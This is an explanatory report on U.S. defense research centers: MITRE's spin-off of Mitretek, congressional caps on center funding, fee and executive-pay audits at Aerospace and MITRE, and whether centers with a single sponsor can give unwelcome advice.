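Defense cuts gave MITRE a reason to look for more civilian work. Funding for the Defense Department's two systems engineering centers fell by 24% after inflation between fiscal years 1990 and 1995, and in October 1994 MITRE laid off 300 of its 5,500 employees. Barry Horowitz, who led MITRE before the split and Mitretek after it, argued that an organization like his needed a wider range of work to attract and keep good engineers.

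Congress was pushing the other way. A 1994 Senate report complained that the operators' other businesses had created "an ambiguous legal, regulatory, organizational, and financial situation". The department responded with new rules, which Kaminski (1996), then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, explained to a House subcommittee in *DoD-Sponsored R&D Centers*. Centers would do only "core" work, meaning work that fitted their mission and needed their special relationship with the sponsor. The sponsor would also review the parent organization's outside work, which had to be in the national interest and not harm the center's work or independence.

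MITRE proposed moving its commercial and other outside work into an affiliate, but the department rejected the plan. The Air Force was also very reluctant to support a similar proposal from the Aerospace Corporation, because it did not think it could avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. MITRE's trustees then decided to divide the company.

Accounts differ on how much choice MITRE had. GAO's March testimony, *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), stated that the department "required" MITRE to spin off a separate corporation. Kaminski told the same subcommittee that day that the department had not specifically mandated the split and that it was MITRE's response to the new rules. GAO's August report, which incorporated technical comments from the department, attributes the decision to MITRE's board. These accounts can be reconciled, because once the department had ruled out an affiliate,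 MITRE could probably keep its defense center only by dropping the other work or transferring it to another organization.

The department was probably so strict with MITRE because of the kind of work MITRE did. The amount of outside work does not explain it, since RAND did about 32% of its work outside its centers, through five divisions, and kept them. RAND mostly wrote studies, while MITRE helped the military choose and supervise contractors, so MITRE's other customers and ambitions mattered more to those contractors. The Bell Report had drawn much the same distinction between RAND and Aerospace in 1962.

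### The terms

About 750 employees, most of them in the Washington area, moved to Mitretek with a $70 million backlog of contracts, according to Nextgov's 1996 trade report *Mitre spinoff targets broader client base*. Judging by what the two outside units received in 1994, the backlog was roughly a year's work.

| | MITRE | Mitretek Systems |
|---|---|---|
| President | Victor DeMarines | Barry Horowitz |
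| Legal form | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Centers | Two, for defense and aviation | None |
| Main customers at the split | The military and the Federal Aviation Administration | Civilian agencies, including the FBI, the Postal Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs |
| Work for companies | None | Planned, through a subsidiary |
| Bidding against companies | Barred for its centers | Ruled out by its own policy |
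| Sole-source contracts | Yes | Yes |

The two companies could not share trustees, officers or staff. Neither could subcontract work to the other, a rule meant to keep people who had worked on defense projects, and what they had learned there, away from Mitretek's customers. The department also wanted the division of assets and liabilities to be auditable. These terms separated the two businesses much more than a firewall inside one company would have. An engineer at MITRE no longer had any institutional reason to care whether Mitretek won a contract, and the president of one company had no authority over the other.

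In October 1996 Kaminski visited MITRE and thanked its staff for their patience during the split. He expected the split to focus MITRE on its centers and "neutralize concerns" that the company used its status to gain an unfair advantage (Kaminski 1996, *DoD-Sponsored FFRDCs*).

### What companies gained

The split dealt with the most serious complaint. The organization that helped the military judge companies' bids no longer sought other work in the same market, and the civilian business was cut off from the defense center's confidential information.

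The split did much less for companies that wanted a chance to bid. Mitretek planned to negotiate sole-source contracts with agencies, as MITRE had done. Nextgov does not name the legal basis, but the exemption in the Competition in Contracting Act covers nonprofit institutions as well as centers, so Mitretek could plausibly use it without being a center. A company that had lost the chance to work on the FBI's fingerprint system because the bureau gave the job to MITRE was no better off when the same engineers continued it at Mitretek. Mitretek was also free of the five-year reviews and the sponsor's approval of each task, so in those respects the government had less control over the work than if a center had done it.

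Some vendors remained skeptical. Ken Johnson, a senior vice president at the contractor Cordant, accepted that the Defense Department and the aviation agency needed an unbiased technical adviser. But he thought most other agencies did not, so Mitretek offered them little that an ordinary systems integrator could not. Johnson's company stood to gain from that view, but it is fair when an agency is buying routine engineering.

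Halasz overstates the effect of the split in writing that it "disarmed" MITRE's critics. In England's *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Federally Funded Research* (1997), the task force that wanted to open most of the centers' work to bids still singled out Aerospace and MITRE's defense center for further cuts. The department itself had found only $43 million of work that did not belong in its centers, which was about 4% of their total funding and less than MITRE alone had given up.

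### MITRE returns to civilian agencies

DeMarines said after the split that MITRE would no longer work for companies or for civilian agencies other than the Federal Aviation Administration. That restriction lasted until 1998, when MITRE began operating a center for the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service. It added a homeland security center in 2009, a health center in 2012 and, in 2014, a cybersecurity center for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Veterans Affairs, whose projects had gone to Mitretek in 1996, became a co-sponsor of the Treasury center in 2008. MITRE says the Social Security Administration and the Department of Commerce are now co-sponsors too.

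None of this broke the rules. The competition ban exempts contracts to operate a center, and the bar on new centers applies only to the Defense Department. An operator that wants to grow therefore has a strong reason to look for civilian sponsors.

Operating a center also brings more oversight than MITRE's civilian work had before 1996, when no sponsor had to justify founding the civilian units or review them every five years. If the main worry is that nobody supervises an operator's outside work, MITRE's return to civilian work through new centers was an improvement on the old units, and probably on Mitretek as well.

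If the worry is how much government engineering work goes to one organization without competition, the problem has grown since 1994. MITRE's civilian work that year, including aviation, was worth $153 million. By Gallo's figures, its five civilian centers spent nearly $1 billion of federal research money in 2024, about three times as much after inflation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain so large a difference. MITRE had 3,500 employees in the late 1990s and more than 9,000 by 2022, although it has since cut jobs after agencies canceled contracts.

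The growth also creates a problem that the 1996 rules did not anticipate, because each sponsor is responsible for its own center and the regulation makes no agency responsible for MITRE as a whole. The Defense Department can review MITRE's other work for conflicts with its own center, but it has no particular reason to check whether the health and tax centers are moving into each other's fields or taking on work that companies could do. MITRE has also resumed working with companies, through the foundation it launched in 2019.

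Horowitz had predicted that his engineers could not keep up the quality of their work for the government without more diversification. MITRE's history does not show whether he was right, because the company spent only about two years confined to defense and aviation. But its quick return to other fields suggests that its leaders disliked having a narrow customer base and that civilian agencies wanted its services.

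Mitretek also outgrew its original role. In 1996 Horowitz did not expect it to become much larger. It changed its name to Noblis in 2007, now has about 2,000 employees, and advises defense and intelligence agencies as well as civilian ones. MITRE and Noblis thus both came to do defense and civilian work, which the split had divided between them.

### Other ways to leave

Mitretek's exit was unusual because the center kept its status and only the outside business left. The System Development Corporation went much further. It began as a group within RAND that trained air defense crews, became a separate nonprofit in the late 1950s, and wrote software for the air defense system that MITRE helped engineer. In 1969 it became a for-profit company and competed for work on the open market. Burroughs, a computer manufacturer, bought it a little over a decade later. This gave other companies the open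 competition they wanted, but the corporation could no longer claim to be neutral, because an agency could hardly ask a Burroughs subsidiary for disinterested advice about which computers to buy.

Aerospace came close to a similar exit in 1996. SAIC, a contractor, proposed a merger in which it would run Aerospace for profit and without center status. Kaminski told MITRE's staff that the department was still studying the idea, but that one possible result was putting the tasks out to bid in small pieces. He added that this might discourage the merger, presumably because SAIC would be buying an engineering staff without guaranteed work. The merger did not happen.

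The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins made the mildest change. It stopped being an FFRDC in the mid-1970s and later became a university affiliated research center, a status that came to carry similar restrictions. By 1996 the department's contracts barred affiliated centers from competing for most of the research money that went to industry. The department also applied its core-work test to the six affiliated centers it then had and found $26 million of work that did not belong there. Congress had also begun to limit what the department could spend at them, as it did for the FFRDCs.

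## How does Congress cap the Defense Department's centers?

Congress limits how much the Defense Department may use its ten centers each year. In the mid-1990s it limited spending. Later it limited staff time instead, and for a long time the cap stayed close to 6,000 staff years. It now limits spending again, although some official descriptions still give the old staff-year limit.

Most other controls on a center apply to a single task, contract or conflict of interest. A sponsor could approve a thousand tasks, each well justified, and still rely on its centers more than Congress wants. The Bell Report warned about this gradual accumulation in 1962, and the ceiling is the only rule that limits the total.

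### From staff years to dollars

According to Gallo, Congress used to worry mainly about the centers' growth and cost. A law first passed in October 1986, now 10 U.S.C. 4126, requires the Defense Department to report each year what it spent at each center and how many "man-years" of work it received. Until 2002, the department also had to include each center's proposed man-years in its budget documents, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

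Congress set the ceiling in a more precise unit, the staff year of technical effort, which GAO defines as nominally 1,810 hours of paid technical work in a year. A full-time job of 40 hours a week comes to 2,080 hours a year, so the unit leaves about 34 days for holidays and leave. Unlike the full-time equivalent, the government's usual measure of employment, a staff year counts only technical work and does not vary with the number of working hours in the year.

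For fiscal year 2021, Congress capped the centers at 6,053 staff years, or about 11 million hours, and assigned 1,148 of the staff years to the five study and analysis centers. This level was typical; the Department of Defense's undated web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* gives the historical total as around 6,000.

| Fiscal year | Text | Ceiling | Part for study centers |
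|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Law | 6,053 staff years | 1,148 staff years |
| 2022 | House bill, July 2021 | 6,336 staff years | 1,148 staff years |
| 2023 | Senate committee draft, July 2022 | $2,601.5 million | $483.0 million |
| 2026 | Law | $2,886.3 million | $461.3 million |

Congress switched from staff years to dollars after 2021, probably in the act for fiscal year 2022 or 2023. In July 2021 a House spending bill still used staff years. A year later the Senate Appropriations Committee (2022) drafted a bill that used dollars. Both bills were only proposals, and neither includes a reason for the unit used.

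The committee's draft would also have cut $192 million from the centers' appropriations. A ceiling alone does not save money, because the department can spend what it withholds from the centers on other contractors, whereas the cut would have removed the money altogether.

Some descriptions of the ceiling are out of date. Gallo's May 2026 report still describes a yearly limit on staff years, but the section of the 2026 act that it cites sets the limit in dollars. The Defense Department's page gives the current ceiling as 6,053 staff years, though it has been updated recently enough to list a university center founded in 2023.

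### Why limiting labor did not limit spending

A likely reason for the change is that limiting hours did little to control costs. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, the ten centers' staff years rose by less than 0.5%, while the department's obligations to them rose by 13%, from $2.31 billion to $2.62 billion. Lincoln Laboratory accounted for more than half of the increase in obligations. Its funding rose by 29%, although its staff years were the same in both years.

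The table divides each center's defense obligations, as GAO reports them, by its staff years.

| | Staff years, FY2019 | Staff years, FY2021 | Cost per staff year, FY2019 | Cost per staff year, FY2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory | 1,134 | 1,134 | $497,000 | $641,000 |
| Aerospace | 1,518 | 1,520 | $371,000 | $398,000 |
| National Security Engineering Center | 2,046 | 2,042 | $350,000 | $381,000 |
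| Software Engineering Institute | 199 | 203 | $383,000 | $412,000 |
| Five study centers | 1,125 | 1,148 | $347,000 | $369,000 |
| All ten centers | 6,028 | 6,053 | $383,000 | $432,000 |

These costs are much higher than salaries because a contract also pays for expenses such as equipment, travel, subcontractors and support staff. Lincoln Laboratory builds prototypes, so it probably buys far more equipment than a study center does. None of that spending counted against a ceiling in staff years. A center could also replace a junior engineer with a senior one at twice the cost and stay under the ceiling.

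### The ceiling in the 2026 act

The present wording is in section 8026(d) of the U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), which became Public Law 119-75. The department may use no more than $2,886.3 million of the act's funds for "professional technical staff-related costs" at its centers, including no more than $461.3 million at the study centers. The limit does not apply to staff years that the national and military intelligence programs pay for. (Other parts of section 8026 restrict how centers use their fees and whether the act's funds can pay their directors.)

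This ceiling is narrower than the one the Senate committee drafted in 2022. The draft covered all funding for the centers, but the act covers only costs related to technical staff, which section 8026 does not define. These costs presumably include salaries and benefits, and perhaps some overhead, but a laboratory's purchase of satellite parts would be hard to count among them. If such purchases are excluded, growth like Lincoln Laboratory's could partly escape the new ceiling as well. The draft also covered any funds available to the department that year, while the act covers only the money it appropriates. Money left over from an earlier act would seem to fall outside the limit.

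The study centers' share is smaller too, at 16% of the total compared with 19% in the draft. This is probably a correction rather than a cut, since in 2021 the study centers had 19% of the staff years but received only 16% of the money, because their staff years cost less than average.

With its next budget request, the department must still report how many staff years it will allocate to each center, by program, and what they will cost. Congress removed a similar requirement from permanent law in 2002.

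The 2026 act covers the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, and Congress must set a separate figure for each later year. When it passes a temporary funding measure instead of a full act, the previous year's terms normally stay in force.

### How much work does the ceiling buy?

The Software Engineering Institute's figures can be used to convert the ceiling into staff years. In fiscal year 2021 the department obligated $83.7 million for 203 staff years at the institute:

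$83.7 million ÷ 203 = about $412,000 per staff year

At that price, the 2026 ceiling would buy considerably more work than the 2021 ceiling allowed:

$2,886.3 million ÷ $412,000 = about 7,000 staff years

But that price is five years old. If costs rose by 3% a year from 2021 to 2026, a staff year would cost about $478,000 and the ceiling would cover about 6,040 staff years, almost exactly the old limit. The institute's own cost per staff year rose faster between 2019 and 2021, by about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the ceiling would cover about 5,840 staff years.

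A ceiling in dollars therefore gets tighter every year unless Congress raises it. Starting from 6,040 staff years, another 3% rise in the cost of a staff year would remove about 175, nearly as many as the whole institute used in 2021. The effect would be larger in a field where pay is rising quickly, such as AI. Under the old ceiling, higher pay raised the department's bill but did not reduce how much work it could order.

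The example has two serious limits. First, the institute accounts for only about 3% of the ten centers' staff years, and its costs are not typical of all of them. Lincoln Laboratory's 2021 cost per staff year would give about 4,500 staff years instead of 7,000. Second, the calculation uses the institute's total cost per staff year, but the act limits only staff-related costs. If those made up three-quarters of the total, the same ceiling would allow a third more staff years. The 2026 ceiling could be looser or tighter than the 2021 one, depending largely on which costs the department counts.

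### Work outside the ceiling

By Gallo's figures, the ten centers spent $4.8 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, about two-thirds more than the 2026 ceiling. Equipment and other non-staff costs probably explain part of the difference. Much of the rest is probably work for intelligence programs and other agencies.

The intelligence exemption leaves the Center for Communications and Computing almost entirely outside the ceiling. The center does mathematical research for the National Security Agency, mostly for intelligence purposes. GAO lists it with six staff years and $1.8 million of defense obligations in 2021, but it spent $85 million of federal research money in 2024.

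Work for civilian agencies does not count toward the cap either, as the Defense Business Board pointed out in 2016. This exemption makes sense in a defense spending act, since a civilian agency's own budget limits what it can buy. But it also lets a center that has used up its defense allowance keep growing by finding customers elsewhere in government, if its sponsor agrees. Gallo discusses the cap as a response to mission creep, yet the exemption gives centers a reason to look for new kinds of customers.

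### How the department divides the allowance

After Congress sets the total, the Pentagon's research and engineering office works out each center's share with the primary sponsors. Each sponsor must keep its center's projects within that share, so it may have to tell an office to wait even if the office has money for its project.

The Defense Business Board doubted that the department divided the allowance very rigorously. GAO's figures give some support to that doubt. The shares of the three largest centers, which together had 78% of the staff years in 2021, changed by less than 1% between 2019 and 2021. The department may have needed much the same work from them each year, or officials may have mostly renewed the previous year's shares.

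The research office helps divide this allowance and also sponsors three of the ten centers. There is no sign in the figures that it favored its own centers, which together had 3,379 staff years in both 2019 and 2021.

### Is the ceiling too low?

The Department of Defense says its sponsors request far more staff years annually than are available. Gallo cites a 2018 GAO report in which defense officials said that the ceiling "significantly constrains" their use of the centers and that some work had to wait until later years.

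Demand probably exceeds supply, but this is weak evidence that the ceiling is too low. Neither Gallo nor the department gives a figure for the gap, and an office that expects to receive less than it requests has a reason to request more. Some offices use the centers for convenience, as the department's inspector general found in 1994, and a higher ceiling would let more of them avoid holding a competition.

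It would be more useful to know what happened to the projects that did not get staff years. The ceiling worked as intended if a company did the work well, but it did harm if an office put off an important radar test because only Lincoln Laboratory had the equipment. The officials' complaint about delays suggests that some projects were harmed in this way, but not how many.

Supporters of the ceiling argue that it makes sponsors put their most important needs first and gives more assurance that the work suits a center. The first claim is more convincing, because a sponsor with a fixed allowance has to choose between tasks, and it cannot rely on competing bids to show whether a task is worth its price. But it may choose the work it wants most rather than the work that most needs a center. For example, it could use its whole share on routine engineering that several companies could do.

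The ceiling's main advantage is that Congress can check a total against a limit without judging whether each task belongs at a center. Those judgments rely heavily on officials who want the work done. The ceiling's weakness is that it is set without regard to need. If a new threat doubled the demand for missile defense research mid-year, the department would have to take staff time from other projects, use money outside the ceiling, or ask Congress to change the limit.

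### The bar on new defense centers

Section 8026(a) of the 2026 act bars the department from using the act's funds to establish a new center. Gallo reports that Congress has included such a bar every year since 1993. The current text covers three possibilities:

- an entirely new organization;
- a separate center under an organization that already runs one;
- a nonprofit consortium made up of existing centers and other nonprofits.

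The last two close obvious loopholes. Without them, RAND might open a fourth defense center, or MITRE and Aerospace might found one together.

The bar on new centers adds little to Congress's control over total spending, because a new center would have to share the same ceiling with the existing ten. It mainly limits how many organizations can receive defense work on these special terms. The newest of the ten, the Software Engineering Institute and RAND's National Defense Research Institute, date from 1984. A newer organization could operate a defense center only by taking over an existing one, and the department has historically not opened those contracts to competition. The bar therefore protects the current operators from new rivals, even if those operators are no longer the best choice.

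The bar does not mention university affiliated research centers, so the department can still form similar relationships under that name. Four of the 15 centers on the department's list date from 2012 or later. The most recent, Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, was founded in 2023. Civilian agencies can still create FFRDCs with their own money.

Under a milder restriction in the 1986 law, an agency must report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense money on a new center. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Limitation on the creation of new FFRDC's* (2026) repeats this rule. All ten current defense centers are older than the law, so none has had to follow this procedure. It could still matter if NASA or the Department of Homeland Security wanted to run a newer center with defense money.

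The 60-day wait would matter for a new defense center only if Congress dropped the yearly bar. At present, supporters of a new center must first persuade Congress to change the appropriations act. If only the 1986 law applied, the department could go ahead after 60 days unless opponents persuaded Congress to stop it.

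## What went wrong with fees, spending and executive pay?

In the mid-1990s, auditors found that the nonprofits running the Defense Department's largest centers had paid for executive holiday parties, first-class flights and home security systems. Nearly all of this spending was legal. The operators used their fees, the money they received on top of reimbursed costs, and almost no rules specified how they could spend the fees.

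### Why does a nonprofit need a fee?

A company's fee is its profit, but a nonprofit has no shareholders to pay. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Contracting Practices for the Use and Operations of DoD-Sponsored Federally Funded Research* (1994) gives two reasons to pay nonprofits a fee anyway: they need operating capital, and they have some necessary expenses that the government will not reimburse. Operators also used fees for research of their own choosing, a practice the Bell Report had defended in 1962.

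The Aerospace Corporation had no money of its own when it was founded in June 1960, so a week later the Air Force advanced it $5 million in working capital, the money that covers wages and bills until customers pay. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the advance spared it from asking a foundation for funds.

An established operator has a similar problem when the government pays late. GAO's November 1995 report on MITRE's fee, *Federally Funded R&D Centers*, shows that in fiscal year 1994 the Army did not fund MITRE's contract until two months after work had begun. By the end of January, MITRE had spent $85.6 million on work for all its customers that it could not yet bill, about 73% of its net worth. It borrowed to fill the gap and paid $866,000 in interest that year. Procurement rules did not let the government reimburse interest, so the military covered this cost through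 MITRE's fee, although its own delays had largely caused it.

Aerospace spent $11.5 million of its $15.5 million Air Force fee on research in fiscal year 1993, according to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (September 1995). The company credited this research with lengthening the life of weather satellite sensors by 50%. It wanted to keep paying for research from the fee because Air Force program managers, who have more immediate goals, might not fund long-term work. That worry is reasonable, but the government could instead reimburse independent research as an ordinary cost, as it did for commercial contractors.

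Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, which both belong to universities, received their money in advance and earned no fee in 1992. The inspector general thought that advance payments could reduce the fees of the independent nonprofits too.

### How well did officials justify the fees?

The Senate Subcommittee on Oversight of Government Management's *Inadequate federal oversight of federally funded research and development centers* (1992) questioned how well agencies managed their centers. According to GAO's later summary, its concerns included whether agencies had adequately justified the fees they paid. Fee amounts, formulas and justifications varied between agencies.

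Two years later the Department of Defense Inspector General put figures on the problem. In fiscal year 1992 the department paid $46.9 million in fees to the six nonprofits that ran eight of its ten centers. The auditors sorted the money by what the operators had done with it:

| Use of the fee | Amount | Auditors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the government could have reimbursed | $31.4 million | Should have been charged to overhead |
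| Money not distributed or not needed that year | $6.6 million | Should not have been paid |
| Interest, gifts, dependents' scholarships, travel and other unallowable costs | $5.0 million | Should not have been paid |
| Facilities and equipment | $3.9 million | Appropriate |

The audit's summary combined the first three rows and reported that the accounting for $43 million was "not correct". That total makes the waste sound much worse than it was, since nearly three-quarters of it went to legitimate costs recorded in the wrong account. The $11.6 million that the auditors would have refused to pay is a better measure of the waste, and it was still a quarter of all the fees.

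Contracting officers were supposed to base each fee on need, but they mostly checked that the total fell within a limit set by a formula the department normally used for commercial firms. One contracting office did not require yearly fee requests from the four centers it handled. Aerospace, MITRE and the Logistics Management Institute, which then ran a defense center, together held about $14.9 million more in working capital than the auditors thought they needed.

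### What did Aerospace and MITRE buy?

The table lists some expenses that GAO reported at the two largest operators. Aerospace paid for its items from a common pool of corporate money that included its fee, while MITRE charged its items directly to its fee.

| Operator and fiscal year | Expense | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, 1993 | Charitable contributions and matching gifts | $562,000 |
| Aerospace, 1993 | Looking for new customers, beyond what the Air Force reimbursed | $521,500 |
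| Aerospace, 1993 | Conference meals and trustee expenses, including meals for spouses | $143,100 |
| Aerospace, 1993 | Personal use of company cars | $58,700 |
| MITRE, 1993 | Holiday party for executives, with 342 guests | $37,719 |
| MITRE, 1993 | Home security system for the president | $5,547 |
| MITRE, 1994 | Extra allowances for relocated employees | $689,265 |
| MITRE, 1994 | First-class airfare and similar travel costs | $79,181 |

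The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' bills for the Pentagon, reviewed MITRE's 1993 fee spending and considered only 11% of it "ordinary and necessary", the test in the Pentagon's rules. MITRE replied that commercial firms had comparable expenses and that it needed the spending to attract and keep good people. It suspended the executive party but kept the company cars and relocation allowances. Aerospace likewise defended its contributions as ordinary business expenses that helped with hiring and community relations, and said it had fully disclosed them to the Air Force.

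The Defense Department told GAO that neither report had found anything improper under the existing rules. This was correct but not very reassuring, because the rules did not define "ordinary and necessary". GAO had recommended in 1969 that officials issue examples of costs a fee could cover, and 26 years later they still had not.

Some of MITRE's bookkeeping seems more serious than the parties, because it could raise the fee itself. The more MITRE expected to earn from other customers, the smaller the fee it needed from the Army and Air Force. It underestimated those earnings in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994, by about $1.2 million in 1994. That year it also charged $270,000 for meeting meals and refreshments that it expected to pay for but never did. GAO did not accuse MITRE of doing either deliberately, and it faulted the contracting officers for not checking the estimates.

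Shared accounts also made it hard to tell who was paying for what. The head of MITRE's air traffic division flew first class to a London conference for $6,486. MITRE claimed the $2,471 coach fare as a cost and charged the rest to a fee account that covered all its customers, although it acknowledged that such trips related to its work for foreign governments.

Ordinary contractors billed the government for similar expenses. The Los Angeles Times' *Contractors Charging U.S. for Concerts and Tennis, Probe Says* reports that Martin Marietta, a manufacturer that also ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, charged the government $263,000 for a Smokey Robinson concert. GAO's *Contract Pricing* found about $2 million of unallowable or questionable overhead at six contractors, on top of almost $1 million that the Pentagon's auditors had already questioned. So competition does not prevent such spending, at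 least where the government reimburses costs.

### Executive pay at Aerospace

Between September 1991 and September 1994, the total salaries of Aerospace's executives rose by 78%, from $2.75 million to $4.91 million, according to GAO's February 1995 report on compensation, *Federally Funded R&D Centers*. The number of executives grew from 22 to 32 and their average salary rose by 23%, while the rest of the staff shrank by 17%. Aerospace also paid two new executives hiring bonuses of $30,000 each, which it first reported as reimbursable costs and later reclassified.

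Much of the increase came from a special raise in June 1992, which averaged 13%. Aerospace told the Air Force about it only three weeks in advance. The Air Force allowed the raise but objected that it had not had time to review it, and asked for an audit.

Aerospace said its salaries had fallen behind the industry's and that technical managers earned too little compared with the people they supervised. It said it added executives to match reorganizations at its customers. It also said it had expected its budget and workload to grow. That last explanation is hard to accept in full, because Aerospace had already cut 423 jobs through layoffs and a retirement program before the raise.

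The audit showed how hard it is to prove that pay is too high. The contract auditors first judged $4.1 million of 1993 compensation unreasonable. Aerospace pointed out that the auditors' salary survey left out bonuses, which Aerospace's officers did not receive, and included industries unlike its own. After three revisions, the auditors had cut the figure to $1.8 million and no longer questioned officers' salaries, but they challenged another $2.1 million, mostly officers' benefits, for lack of documentation. The Air Force withheld about $1.4 million until it could decide what technical salaries were reasonable, and the 1994 contract required 60 days' notice of any major unplanned raise.

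The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Compensation to Presidents, Senior Executives, and Technical Staff at Federally Funded Research* (1995) compared pay at the organizations that ran defense research centers. Their presidents earned up to $325,000, about as much as the heads of for-profit engineering and research firms but more than most heads of nonprofits. All the presidents earned more than a cabinet secretary, whose salary was $148,400. The comparisons with other organizations were weak because the nonprofit survey covered only 18 organizations, including the California Dental Association and the Christian Children's Fund, and the for-profit survey covered 13, two of which were defense centers themselves.

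The evidence on pensions was stronger. Retirement contributions for the presidents of two operators, which the public version of the audit does not name, came to $207,459 and $132,900 in 1994. The most the government would have contributed for a cabinet secretary was $24,338. One officer who retired on a salary of $233,000 also received $666,418 in deferred pay. The operators could not justify these plans by pointing to market rates, because none of the surveys they used covered officers' pensions.

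### Which rules followed?

Congress acted before all the audits were finished. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1995 restricted charitable contributions. In response, Aerospace agreed to stop making them with Defense Department money, and MITRE stopped matching its employees' gifts to colleges. The appropriations act for the same year barred the department, starting in July 1995, from paying anyone at its centers more than a cabinet secretary's salary. Sixteen Aerospace executives were paid more than that.

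The Defense Department also wrote the guidance that GAO had first requested in 1969. According to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995), a web page that tracks the MITRE recommendations, operators must now detail the unreimbursed costs they want a fee to cover. The fee cannot cover costs that procurement law expressly disallows, but the military services still decide which other costs it can cover.

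Section 8026(c) of the annual appropriations act now bars defense centers from using department money, including fees, for new buildings outside military bases, contract overruns or certain charitable gifts. The ban on gifts clearly matches the complaints about Aerospace and MITRE. The ban on covering overruns addresses a problem like the one at MITRE, which in 1994 used fee to write off $310,845 in losses on contracts with the German government. The audits of the two companies' fees do not describe any scandal over a new building, though Aerospace paid for building depreciation mainly from its fee.

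Section 8026(b) limits payments to the centers' directors and consultants. GAO's *Defense Research and Development* counted 186 trustees and advisers at the defense centers in 1993. Five of the eight operators used some non-federal funds to pay for them, which would make a limit on federal money harder to enforce.

The cap on reimbursable pay applies to contractors across the government. The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 set it at $487,000 a year for each employee, and annual adjustments raised it to $671,000 by 2025. Adjusted for inflation, that is about twice the 1995 limit for defense centers. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills they need, which could matter to a center that hires AI researchers.

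### Do the rules stop waste or move it?

The combined fees that the Army and Air Force paid MITRE fell by about two-thirds, from $17.8 million in fiscal year 1994 to $5.7 million in 1995. The whole reduction came from moving research to a different account. The 1994 fee included $12.4 million for independent research, which the services began to reimburse through overhead in 1995. Excluding that research, the fee rose slightly, from $5.4 million to $5.7 million.

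Reimbursing research as a cost had a benefit, because auditors routinely examine overhead and did not routinely examine fees. But the department conceded that it would not necessarily reduce its total payments.

A ban on using fee for a particular purpose is also easy to get around if an operator has other income. In 1993 the Air Force told Aerospace not to use fee to look for new customers beyond an agreed limit. Aerospace said it paid the extra $521,500 from other corporate funds. But GAO noted that the way Aerospace spent all its money affected how much fee it needed next. Aerospace could have spent those other funds on equipment instead and asked for a smaller fee the following year. A ban on using any department money, like the one in section 8026(c), is broader, but an operator with other income can still get around it.

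Pay limits have the same weakness, because they restrict what the government pays rather than what an employee receives. Until 1993, Aerospace charged part of its president's salary to corporate funds, which included the fee, to avoid a dispute over whether the government should reimburse it. The 1995 limit was also unclear for operators with several customers, and the Department of Defense Inspector General asked the Pentagon to clarify whether it applied to the whole salary or only to the department's share. For example, if MITRE's president had earned $200,000, the department's share would have been $148,000, just under the limit, because the department provided 74% of MITRE's funding.

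The rules did stop some spending, such as the gifts, and requiring operators to itemize their requests probably discourages the most embarrassing items. But these sums were small. The $1.9 million Aerospace spent on unreimbursed expenses in 1993 was less than 0.5% of its revenue.

Ordinary salaries matter far more. The defense operators employed 6,427 technical staff in 1994, and GAO's *Defense Research and Development* (1996) put the average salary of their executives, managers and professionals at $73,000 in 1993. On those figures, overpaying the technical staff by 5% would have cost about $23 million a year, twice the fees the inspector general would have refused to pay. There was some reason for concern, since at five of the eight operators more technical staff had very high salaries than their experience could explain. A cap of $671,000 affects only the few people at the top, so it does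 not limit these salaries.

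## Can a center with one sponsor give unwelcome advice?

The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a center to be objective and independent. But the sponsor assigns the center's work, pays for it and decides at least every five years whether to continue the arrangement. If a center reports that its sponsor's favorite program is failing, it may be criticizing the people who control its funding and renewal.

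A center's dependence on its sponsor, like an outside interest, can give it a reason to soften its conclusions. The conflict-of-interest rules do little about this because they focus on outside interests and treat dependence on the sponsor as normal.

### Does security make advisers candid?

According to Gallo, the regulation treats a long relationship as a way to keep a center objective. A consulting firm that must win its next contract in six months has a reason to tell its customer what the customer wants to hear, especially if a rival will. A center faces no such rival and has no product to sell. Its staff can also expect to still be there if a weapon they praised fails, and they may know a program well enough to dispute an official's account of it.

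The opposing argument is that a center that loses a customer can't easily look for another, as a consulting firm could, because of the competition ban and the limits on outside work. The Bell Report raised a similar concern about RAND in 1962. Sponsors also judge centers partly by customer ratings, and an official who has just received bad news may give a lower rating.

The first argument depends on the center's funding being secure. That funding is less secure than a five-year agreement suggests, because the government funds the center through separate tasks and can cancel them at any time.

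The risk to a center also depends on who finds its advice unwelcome. An official who pays for a study of somebody else's program may be glad to hear that the program is in trouble. The center is in more danger when it criticizes the official who is paying, or someone above that official.

Recent events can show how easily a center loses work. They are much less useful for judging how often analysts tone down their drafts to avoid trouble, because doing so leaves little trace.

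### The Institute for Defense Analyses loses a customer

One of the institute's three centers supports the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The institute analyzed tests for this office and stored its test data. This arrangement made unwelcome advice easier to give, because the office wanted to find faults in weapons, and the institute wasn't doing this work for the military services that ran the programs.

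On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. The following Monday, the Institute for Defense Analyses received a notice terminating all its tasks for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The institute's president, Norton Schwartz, told employees that it could not keep its current staff and that the loss affected the whole organization. Its leaders had thought this unlikely. By the end of that week, they had decided to cut jobs but had not yet dismissed anyone.

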